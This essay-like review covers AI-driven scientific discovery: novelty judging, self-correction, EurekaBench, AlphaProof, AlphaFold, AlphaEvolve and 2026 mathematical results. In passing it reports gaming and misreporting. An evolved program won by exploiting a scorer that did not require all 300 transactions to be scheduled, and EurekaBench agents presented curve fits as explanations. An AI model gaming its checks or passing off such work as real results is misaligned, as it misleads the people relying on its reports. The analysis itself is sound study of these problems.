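If models suggest familiar ideas because they know the familiar answers, removing that knowledge might make them more original. In November 2026, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Not Knowing*. They compare a model without that knowledge to an outsider who enters a field without its habits of thought.

They used two methods to make models ignorant of one topic at a time. They trained a model with about a billion weights from scratch on data with every document on the topic removed. Training from scratch would have cost too much for a model with seven billion weights, so they kept training a pre-trained one on examples that left out the topic until it did badly on questions about that topic. This second method deliberately uses catastrophic forgetting, which is one of the obstacles to Sutton's OaK design.

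D'Ambrosio and colleagues then asked each model to invent something within the topic missing from its knowledge. For dental hygiene, one request was for a tool to clean teeth. They compared the results with those of an ordinary model of the same size, both with and without an instruction to pretend it had never heard of the topic. Each version produced 32 ideas for each of three requests. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, developed every idea into a concrete proposal. Another, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the ideas and proposals from 1 to 10 for novelty, usefulness and feasibility.

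The ordinary small model suggested a floss holder and a Bluetooth toothbrush. The model trained without text about dental hygiene suggested a mouth-cleaning drone and a "tongue stone", which is pushed around the teeth with the tongue. On average, the second model's ideas scored significantly higher for novelty and lower for feasibility. After Gemini had worked on the ideas, the difference in feasibility disappeared but the difference in novelty remained. Telling the ordinary model to pretend it had no knowledge of dental hygiene did not have the same effect, and it sometimes ignored the instruction.

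In the model with seven billion weights, forgetting a subject raised the novelty scores for dental hygiene, vaccination and neuroevolution, a method of designing neural networks by simulated evolution. It did not help with backpropagation, and the smaller model gained nothing on neuroevolution. D'Ambrosio and colleagues think a model has to be capable enough to produce something sensible about a subject before forgetting it can help. They have not tried the method on a model close in size to the leading ones.

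In Campbell's terms, removing the knowledge made the variation blinder. The first ideas became more novel and, for the smaller model, less practical, a trade-off that Sutton's argument supports. Gemini then supplied the knowledge needed to make them workable in theory, but nobody built a tongue stone to test whether it cleans teeth.

But Gemini was a poor judge of which ideas to keep. When D'Ambrosio and colleagues let it choose freely, it tended towards conventional solutions and sometimes replaced an odd suggestion with its own. They had to instruct it to keep to the idea it received and, if there were several, to pick the most surprising. A selector that prefers conventional ideas could discard the variations that matter most to discovery.

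The novelty scores depend on GPT-5.6 Luna's judgments, so whether the gain is real depends largely on how well a language model can judge novelty. The researchers also found that the ideas differed in wording and meaning from the ordinary model's, but this doesn't show that they were original.

### Language models as judges of novelty

A month earlier, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and several partner institutions had published a study of this question, *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. They counted a paper as novel if the conference had accepted it, its ratings were in the top tenth for its area, and most of its reviewers praised its originality while none disputed it. Papers counted as low in novelty met the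 opposite conditions. The models saw only the abstracts, with experimental results removed.

In another version of the test, Sternlicht and colleagues used ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the less novel ones. They gave the model only the name of a research area and assumed that an idea from a single attempt would be less novel than one from the top papers. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from the model, and chose the human idea every time.

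With the standard instructions, judges given one human idea at a time scored between 61 and 81 out of 100 (guessing would score roughly 50). Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and reached 89 when the less novel ideas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models can therefore separate very original ideas from unoriginal ones fairly well, but this was an easy version of the task, since the papers came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings.

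The judges were also very sensitive to how the researchers worded the question. In one test, GPT-5.4 had to pick the more novel of two ideas. One version of the instructions mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the researchers deleted this remark and asked only which idea was novel, the judge's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Ties counted as errors, so indecision may explain some of the drop. The judge's verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. This instability doesn't depend on whether the researchers had labeled the ideas correctly, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

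More reasoning made little difference to how well the judges assessed novelty, and supplying related papers helped some judges but misled others. In one case, a judge had agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel, but after reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. Most new ideas combine old ones, so a judge that rejects ideas for this reason will reject a lot of good science. Two systems that other researchers had built specifically to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

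Sternlicht and colleagues also had the judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model. Changing only the instructions moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. D'Ambrosio and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured the value of forgetting. They scored every model with the same instructions, which is fair in one sense, but other reasonable instructions might have produced a larger lead or none.

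*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) asked six recent models to rate 1,381 ideas that experts had already scored for novelty from 1 to 5. The models were off by about one point on average, but they mostly answered 3 or 4. They rarely identified the least novel ideas or the most novel ones, which someone looking for a discovery most needs to find. On a measure that weights the five scores equally, the best model reached 17.1 out of 100, while random guessing would reach about 20 if all five scores were equally common.

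### A judge trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues found the same clustering when they asked three language models to score the hypotheses that the scientists in their study had rated. Encouraging the models to use the whole scale hardly spread their scores out. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, and at 0.35, one set of scores accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

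The models did better when the researchers asked them to compare two hypotheses directly. The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, then agreed with the scientist about which was more novel 61% of the time. In a set of 26,731 conference submissions, reviewers also agreed with each other 61% of the time about which of two papers they preferred. But the model's answers changed when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning, as in the Ai2 study.

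They then trained a judge of their own. Starting from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, they trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, so it did not matter whether that scientist was generous or strict. The model gives each hypothesis a score r, and the scores imply a probability that the scientist preferred A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

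If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted probability that the scientist prefers A is about 0.73. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the scientist's actual choice, much as pre-training does with the next token. Here that value is 0.31 if the scientist preferred A and 1.31 if the scientist preferred B. An extra term pushes the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were far apart.

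Given pairs of hypotheses it had not seen before, the biology version picked the more novel one 69% of the time, the more feasible one 62% and the more probable one 67%. The social science version scored 64%, 62% and 67%. Existing models for predicting human preferences scored close to 50% on the same task.

So supervised learning can provide some of the evaluation that Sutton says generative models lack, but the resulting judge is weak. A perfect judge would provide one bit of information about each pair, while one that is right 69% of the time provides about 0.11 bits. The judge has also learned scientists' preferences, presumably including a preference for ideas similar to their own, and it has no way to test whether a popular hypothesis is false.

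### Finding their own mistakes

A system that works alone has to judge its own output as well as other people's. In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises an answer without outside information, such as a test result or a hint that something is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) says a growing body of work shows that models' ability to do this is limited. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) cites earlier findings that the main difficulty is noticing errors rather than fixing them, and that revision can make answers worse.

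For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then reviews all its answers. It corrects 30% of its 20 wrong answers, which gains 6, but spoils 10% of its 80 right ones, which loses 8. Its score drops to 78. A weaker model that starts with 50 right and corrects and spoils answers at the same rates gains 15, loses 5 and rises to 60. The more answers a model gets right at first, the more accurate its review has to be to raise its score.

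*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found another disadvantage for stronger models. Weaker ones, including GPT-3.5, repaired their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger model in the comparison. This may be because a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. If an error comes from misunderstanding the subject, the same misunderstanding will affect the model's check.

There is also contrary evidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) cites studies in which models got better results by checking their own reasoning, including one in which the same model made many attempts in parallel and checked its work over repeated rounds. It also cites work showing that a model's internal activity can contain the right answer while the model keeps writing a wrong one. This fits Bangera and Gupta's finding that simple probes could often detect flawed reasoning inside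 a small model.

Language models can therefore check their own writing, but not reliably, and outside checks usually work better. Much of this research tested models about as old as GPT-3.5, which is very old by the standards of late 2026, so it is a poor guide to how well the leading models check themselves.

### Agents that can run experiments

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tests much newer models and lets them experiment. The researchers worked with scientists to prepare 26 problems in neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, geophysics, chemistry and computer science. Each begins with an observation that existing theory does not fully explain. In one, different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. An agent has four hours and up to 1,000 steps to investigate with a simulator or a similar tool. It must then submit an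 explanation and a program that uses it to make predictions.

Geng and colleagues scored the predictions on data the agents had not seen. They also had two AI judges decide whether each explanation was consistent with basic facts of the field and whether it supported the insights experts had listed, 306 in all. One such insight might be why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

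| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Problems with a basic violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two best of the seven agents predicted almost as well as the scientists' own explanations did, but the agents' explanations supported far fewer insights. Experts who read the records found that agents often adjusted a model until it fitted the data and then presented the fit as an explanation. In the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that one of its results might be an artefact of a simulator setting, but did not change the setting to check.

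The comparison favours the human scientists in some ways. Their explanations came from published research rather than four hours' work, and the experts drew many of the insights on the list from that same research. An agent that found something important but unexpected would get no credit for it. But the AI judges seem to have been generous. The fusion expert thought Claude Fable 5.1's submission was the best of those they reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

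These agents could carry out all three of Sutton's steps. They did well when they had a number to improve, but poorly when they had to decide what was worth testing. On two of the problems, Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the list of insight questions in advance, and the part of its overall score that came from insights rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. They point out that scientists who meet a puzzling observation for the first time have no such list.

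## Systems that generate, test and keep results

Most of the systems Sutton credits with discovery have a clear measure of success. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero are trained to win board games, Lyft's ride-matching system learns which pairings of drivers and passengers work well, and AlphaProof's proofs must pass a proof checker. AlphaFold is the hardest to fit into his three steps of generating, testing and keeping results.

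| System | Variation | Evaluation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A network suggests moves | A second network estimates who is winning, and finished games show who won | The program plays the move its search favours, and training reinforces winning play |
| AlphaProof | A network suggests proof steps | Lean checks each step, and the network estimates how much work remains | Verified proofs become answers and training data |
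| AlphaFold | Very little: a few slightly different predictions | Training compares predictions with known structures, and the trained network estimates its own accuracy | Training adjusts the weights, and users keep the confident predictions |
| Claude Code | A language model writes code | Tests, error messages and the user | Changes that work stay in the project's files |

### AlphaGo and move 37

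To build AlphaGo, Google DeepMind first used supervised learning on about 30 million positions to train a network to predict the moves of strong human players. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind used positions from such games, each labeled with the eventual winner, to train a second network to estimate who is winning. During a match, the first network suggested moves, and the program searched many turns ahead through those moves and the likely replies. It then played the move it had explored most, usually one that kept leading to good positions.

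AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its network trained to imitate human players estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo's search found that the move led to good positions, and AlphaGo won the game. The move is an excellent example for Sutton because AlphaGo chose it by evaluating where it led, despite its low probability under imitation.

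But imitation also helped AlphaGo find good moves. A Go position can offer more than 200 legal moves, and the network trained to imitate human players narrowed them to a few worth exploring. The developers found that this network guided the search better than a version improved by reinforcement learning, even though that version played better on its own. They suspected that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. AlphaZero later surpassed the best human players without using human games, so imitation is useful in Go but not essential.

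### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. A network with three billion weights reads the current state of a proof in Lean, suggests next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the suggestions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the search concentrates on the most promising branches. The system loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs.

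AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained by supervised learning on 300,000 steps from human proofs. For the reinforcement learning stage, a language model translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove whatever the statement said. It then learned from its own successes, which made its suggestions much better. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, while earlier versions could not solve as many even with vastly more simulations.

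More computation at the time of use also helped. With two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, AlphaProof solved 33.2% of the Olympiad problems in the test set, which excluded geometry. With 12 hours, it solved 43.7%. For harder problems, it can generate simpler or more general variants, train on those and then return to the original. This raised the share to 58.3% and used an average of 500 chip-days per problem. More than half of the problems it solved therefore needed only the two-minute search, but some required the system to keep learning after it had received the problem, as Sutton thinks an AI system should.

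Experts translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that could also run code, proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. The right answer was always among the candidates, but a prover had to establish which one it was.

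These proofs were discoveries for AlphaProof but not for mathematics, because the people who set the problems already had solutions. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to invent new ones.

### AlphaFold and Goldberg's objection

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring this shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues introduced in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

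AlphaFold first gathers similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often has to fit a change in the other. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* explains that one part of the network works out these relationships and another builds a three-dimensional model from them. AlphaFold then feeds its output back in as input three times, which refines one answer but doesn't choose among rival answers.

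Training penalized AlphaFold for differences between its predictions and protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Rothman (2023) emphasized in *Starting at Go*, a commentary on a prize for AlphaFold, that the system was built on decades of such measurements. AlphaFold therefore learned from examples with known answers, which is supervised learning even by a strict definition.

AlphaFold 2 did extremely well on proteins whose structures it had not seen. Since 1994, researchers in a regular competition called CASP have predicted protein structures from sequences while other groups determine the structures experimentally, and independent assessors then compare the results, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 scored a total of 244.0 and the second-placed team scored 92.1. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human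 proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) then applied it to nearly all human proteins. AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in them, compared with the 17% that experiments had covered.

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, objected that Sutton was applying a double standard. Once trained, AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without testing it against the real protein, so it can't recognise a good output any more than a language model can. If that prevents a language model's outputs from being discoveries, AlphaFold's aren't either. If AlphaFold's predictions are discoveries, evaluation during training may be enough for discovery, and Sutton has lost his main reason for ruling out language models.

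Sutton's best reply is that AlphaFold differs from a base language model in two ways. Training penalizes AlphaFold for departing from measured protein structures, and a language model for departing from text that people wrote. AlphaFold also gives each prediction a confidence score, as *Deep learning in bioinformatics* notes. A biologist with 1,000 predictions can rely on the confident ones and send the rest to a laboratory, so the system provides a kind of evaluation when it runs. Its developers used the same scores in training. They had one version predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new version on those and the measured structures.

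This reply explains why people can trust AlphaFold more than a base language model, but it undermines Sutton's larger argument. AlphaFold learned to estimate its own accuracy from the measured structures, by supervised learning. If its confidence score counts as evaluation, supervised learning can supply the step that Sutton says it can't. Appealing to nature doesn't help him either, because in his argument about outputs he treats data from reality like data from people, as good but not novel. AlphaFold also has hardly any variation to select from.

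Sutton could take AlphaFold off his list by calling it a superb instrument and saying that a discovery happens only when somebody confirms a prediction. His argument about process would then be consistent, but AlphaFold would still be strong evidence against the claim that absorbing patterns from examples can't by itself produce new knowledge. In CASP, AlphaFold predicted structures that had not been made public, far more accurately than guessing could explain. If a protein has 100 links and each can take only three positions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and picking out one takes about 158 bits of information. If experiments would confirm nine out of ten confident predictions, a successful confirmation adds only about 0.15 bits, so nearly all of the selection happens earlier, inside a network that learned from examples.

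Goldberg is therefore right that Sutton can't credit AlphaFold with discovery and also maintain his general argument. But AlphaFold's success doesn't show that evaluation in training is enough for every kind of discovery. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 measured protein structures, and the same physics governs the proteins whose structures it predicts. Few open questions in science have that many solved examples to learn from.

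### Claude Code

Claude Code presents the opposite difficulty, because it clearly evaluates its work but a language model produces its ideas. If a user asks it to speed up a slow program, the harness tests and times each change the model proposes, and the changes that make the program faster without breaking it stay in the files.

A critic could say that Sutton concedes the argument by including Claude Code, because every idea in the faster program came from the language model and the harness only ran commands. Sutton can answer that running the program supplies information the model didn't have. The model could only predict that a change would save time until the test measured the result. Without the harness, the same model would have to output whichever version looked best.

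This reply works better than the one for AlphaFold because the test result comes from outside the model. But it is incomplete, because the harness mostly runs the commands the model gives it. For example, if the model wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, it might write a calendar function with that mistake and a test that expects the function to accept 29 February 2100, and the test would pass. The model also decides which failures matter and when to stop, so much of the evaluation depends on its own judgement, which it learned partly from examples and partly from RLVR.

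The model and the tests are too closely linked in Claude Code to tell how much each contributes. This is easier to tell in systems that keep the scoring entirely separate from the language model.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch was an early system of this kind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Lines wrap around at the edges of the grid. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, so the grid has 6,561 points in eight dimensions.

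The researchers wrote a simple procedure that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch prompted the model with two earlier functions, the better one last, to get a new one. It then ran the new function, discarded it if it didn't work, and otherwise stored it with the size of the resulting set as its score. To preserve variety, FunSearch kept several separate populations of functions. Every four hours it emptied the worst half of the populations and restarted each with the best function from one of the remaining populations.

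FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The search took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, about 24 runs would give an even chance of success.

The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and nobody had trained it on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought of the model as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas", which is close to the role Sutton gives generative models. People also contributed ideas. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result.

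FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, is not on Sutton's list, but it fits his account better than AlphaFold does. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, it works as follows:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve, along with a few others for inspiration, and gives them to a language model with their scores.
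3. The model proposes an edit. A fast model supplies many proposals, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program. It can start with easy tests and drop a program that does badly before reaching the hard ones.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which favours good programs but keeps some variety. The loop then returns to step 2.

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines, but AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, took 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Google's data centres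 also use a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues describe the language model as the part that introduces variation and say that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months on this, uncovering hidden constraints and finding the scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments, which rules out much of natural science.

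### Removing parts of the loop

Sutton's third step, keeping the best, can mean only saving the best result to return at the end, or also using good results as starting points for new attempts. Suppose an improvement needs 15 changes, and each turns up once in 20 proposals. If every change raises the score a little, a system that builds on good results will find all 15 in about 300 proposals. A system that starts afresh each time needs all 15 at once, which happens about once in 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. But if the language model can write a good solution on the first attempt, building on earlier attempts helps much less.

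Novikov and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same starting program every time. They still scored every result, so the test removed only the second kind of retention. AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the "kissing number" problem of finding how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. It also did worse on both when they left background information out of the prompt, and on matrix multiplication when they used only a small language model. A better generator therefore helped even with the same evaluator.

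*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports that evolutionary search without a language model solved nothing on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Random edits to a program rarely produce anything useful, however good the test is, whereas a language model has learned from human code what a sensible edit looks like. Some of the language model's success may have come from memory, since the puzzles were public.

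A bad evaluator can be just as damaging, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will also spread solutions that exploit errors in the scoring. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program had to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The winning program scored five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only three of them, which worked because the scorer didn't check that all 300 were included. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same trick. When the researchers required complete schedules, evolution's advantage over independent sampling on this task fell from a factor of about 5 to 1.02.

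### Evolution against repeated sampling

Several 2026 studies compared evolutionary search with asking a model for many separate solutions and keeping the best. Both methods have variation and evaluation, so the difference in their performance shows how much building on earlier results helps.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), Gideoni, Risi and Gal compared methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of them. A slightly more elaborate method, in which the model saw randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without crashing, whatever their scores, did so on six. The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual results. Gideoni and colleagues add that another group later found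 a very simple evolutionary method competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

Oved and colleagues found that the usual comparison between evolution and sampling favours evolution. Researchers tend to give both methods the same number of attempts, but an evolutionary request includes earlier programs and so uses more tokens, nearly six times as many on average. The group compared three evolutionary methods with sampling on five tasks, using equal numbers of tokens. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 method-task pairs, and sampling was slightly ahead in one of these. In the other three pairs, evolution's advantage was 23% to 28%.

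All three large gains came on the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this is because a good arrangement can keep improving through many small edits, much as in the example with 15 changes. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly stopped improving, so a larger budget might have widened the gap.

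Evolution did better than sampling in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which concerned programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving, while sampling gained little after its first few attempts. But this study counted proposals rather than tokens, a comparison that Oved and colleagues criticize. The budget can also change which evolutionary method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found a task on which the method that looked worst with one run was the best with forty.

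Simpler systems than AlphaEvolve can also build on earlier results. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program so far and repeatedly asked a model to improve it. With the same number of responses, this beat sampling them separately on two of three mathematical problems and made no clear difference on the third. On one problem, packing 26 circles into a square, it set a record among published methods in under five hours. The researchers also tried adjusting the model's weights during the search. This often raised the average score but lowered the best score, which is the one that matters for a discovery.

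Elaborate systems also waste effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines these systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, tuning the numerical settings of one program from partway through a run often matched or beat the run's final result. Much of the later "evolution" therefore consisted of adjusting numbers, which ordinary software can do without a language model.

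In the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, how people set up the problem could matter more than the search method. In one of the nine problems, the goal was to find the lowest upper bound on a mathematical constant. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large. None of the search methods could have made that change, because the formulation was part of the scoring code, which they were not allowed to edit.

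## Mathematical discoveries by AI in 2026

In January 2026, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, told *MIT Technology Review* that language models were not ready to make a game-changing discovery. "Maybe they'll get there," he added. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) dropped the word "game-changing", which turned the remark into a statement about novel discoveries of any kind. A reader objected in the comments that Weil had meant an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field", which he didn't think science needed in order to speed up.

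Weil was otherwise optimistic. In the same interview, The Decoder reported, he said he expected 2026 to be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering. Others' views were closer to Slashdot's headline. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, told the magazine that models seemed mainly to combine existing results, "sometimes incorrectly". Before the year's breakthroughs, Scientific American described AI as "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math".

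By December, AI had helped to settle two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and many other well-known questions. A single AI discovery can refute the claim that generative AI never makes discoveries, but it doesn't show how often AI makes them. It is harder to tell whether the model could have succeeded without reinforcement learning, tools or people, and the answer depends largely on what tested its ideas during the search.

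### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. In a large grid of whole-number points, a typical point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns each distance of 5 into 1. Larger, well-chosen distances give even more neighbours, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with the number of pairs eventually falling below n^1.01, n^1.001 and every other fixed power above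 1 as n grows.

The model proved that some fixed power above 1 is achievable for infinitely many n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the power can be 1.014. The extra factor of n^0.014 is only about 25 even with 10^100 points, but as n grows it eventually exceeds any factor the conjecture allows.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of ever more complicated number systems. Suppose that stage f of such a sequence gives A^f points, and each has about B^f others at distance 1, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Since n = A^f, the number of pairs is about

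½ × A^f × B^f = ½ × n^(1 + log B / log A).

With A = 1,000 and B = 2, the exponent would be about 1.1 at every stage. Erdős had used more and more primes in one number system, so his advantage in the exponent faded as n grew. The model instead kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable sequences of number systems, but had not used them for this problem.

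OpenAI had not designed the model specifically for mathematics or given it a program for searching through proof strategies. Staff tried it on a collection of Erdős problems that included the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". People then improved the explanation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

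OpenAI did not mention the model using a proof checker or any other outside test during that attempt. But the model tried and rejected ideas in its chain of thought, the text it wrote while working on the problem. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, found that the model went through a vast number of ideas, mostly attempts to build a counterexample. It quickly moved on from most of them, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. This looks like variation, evaluation and selective retention within a single piece of text.

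Number theorists checked the proof, and Daniel Litt wrote that he quickly convinced himself it was correct. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), researchers later translated it into 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming two results from the earlier literature. People also simplified the argument. The model's proof controlled the behaviour of several primes at once, and Sawin noticed that one was enough.

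### How original the proof was

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". It used tools familiar to number theorists, but it was surprising that they applied to a problem in plane geometry. Shankar was more generous, crediting current models with "original ingenious ideas".

According to Sawin, people probably missed the construction because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Any such system gives essentially the same bound as before, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity. He had considered letting the complexity grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

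Thomas Bloom, who runs a website devoted to Erdős's problems, said that to find a counterexample, a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory. If one suitable mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the right group of experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

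Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without hints might have to try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits give about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits give about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be "Look for a counterexample", and a later one might suggest number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guessed that the hints would be fairly short in total. He thought the proof of a closely related result, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have needed much longer hints.

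The result is still a discovery by the criteria Simonton borrows from American patent law, since it was new, settled an important question and surprised the experts. According to Sutton's argument about outputs, a generative model cannot produce such a discovery. The hints also show how much of the selection the model did itself, because nobody told it to look for a counterexample or which number systems to try.

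### Counterexamples and the ten problems of August

According to the research group Epoch AI, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn a point's coordinates into new ones. Under the conjecture, if such a rule changes all volumes by the same nonzero factor, another polynomial rule can undo it. Alpöge's counterexample is a rule in three dimensions that meets this condition but that no polynomial rule can undo.

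Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, points out that the counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a huge number of possibilities. He thinks the AI combined something like learned intuition with extensive computational search. The problem is well suited to Sutton's three steps because a computer can test a candidate counterexample by routine algebra.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model.

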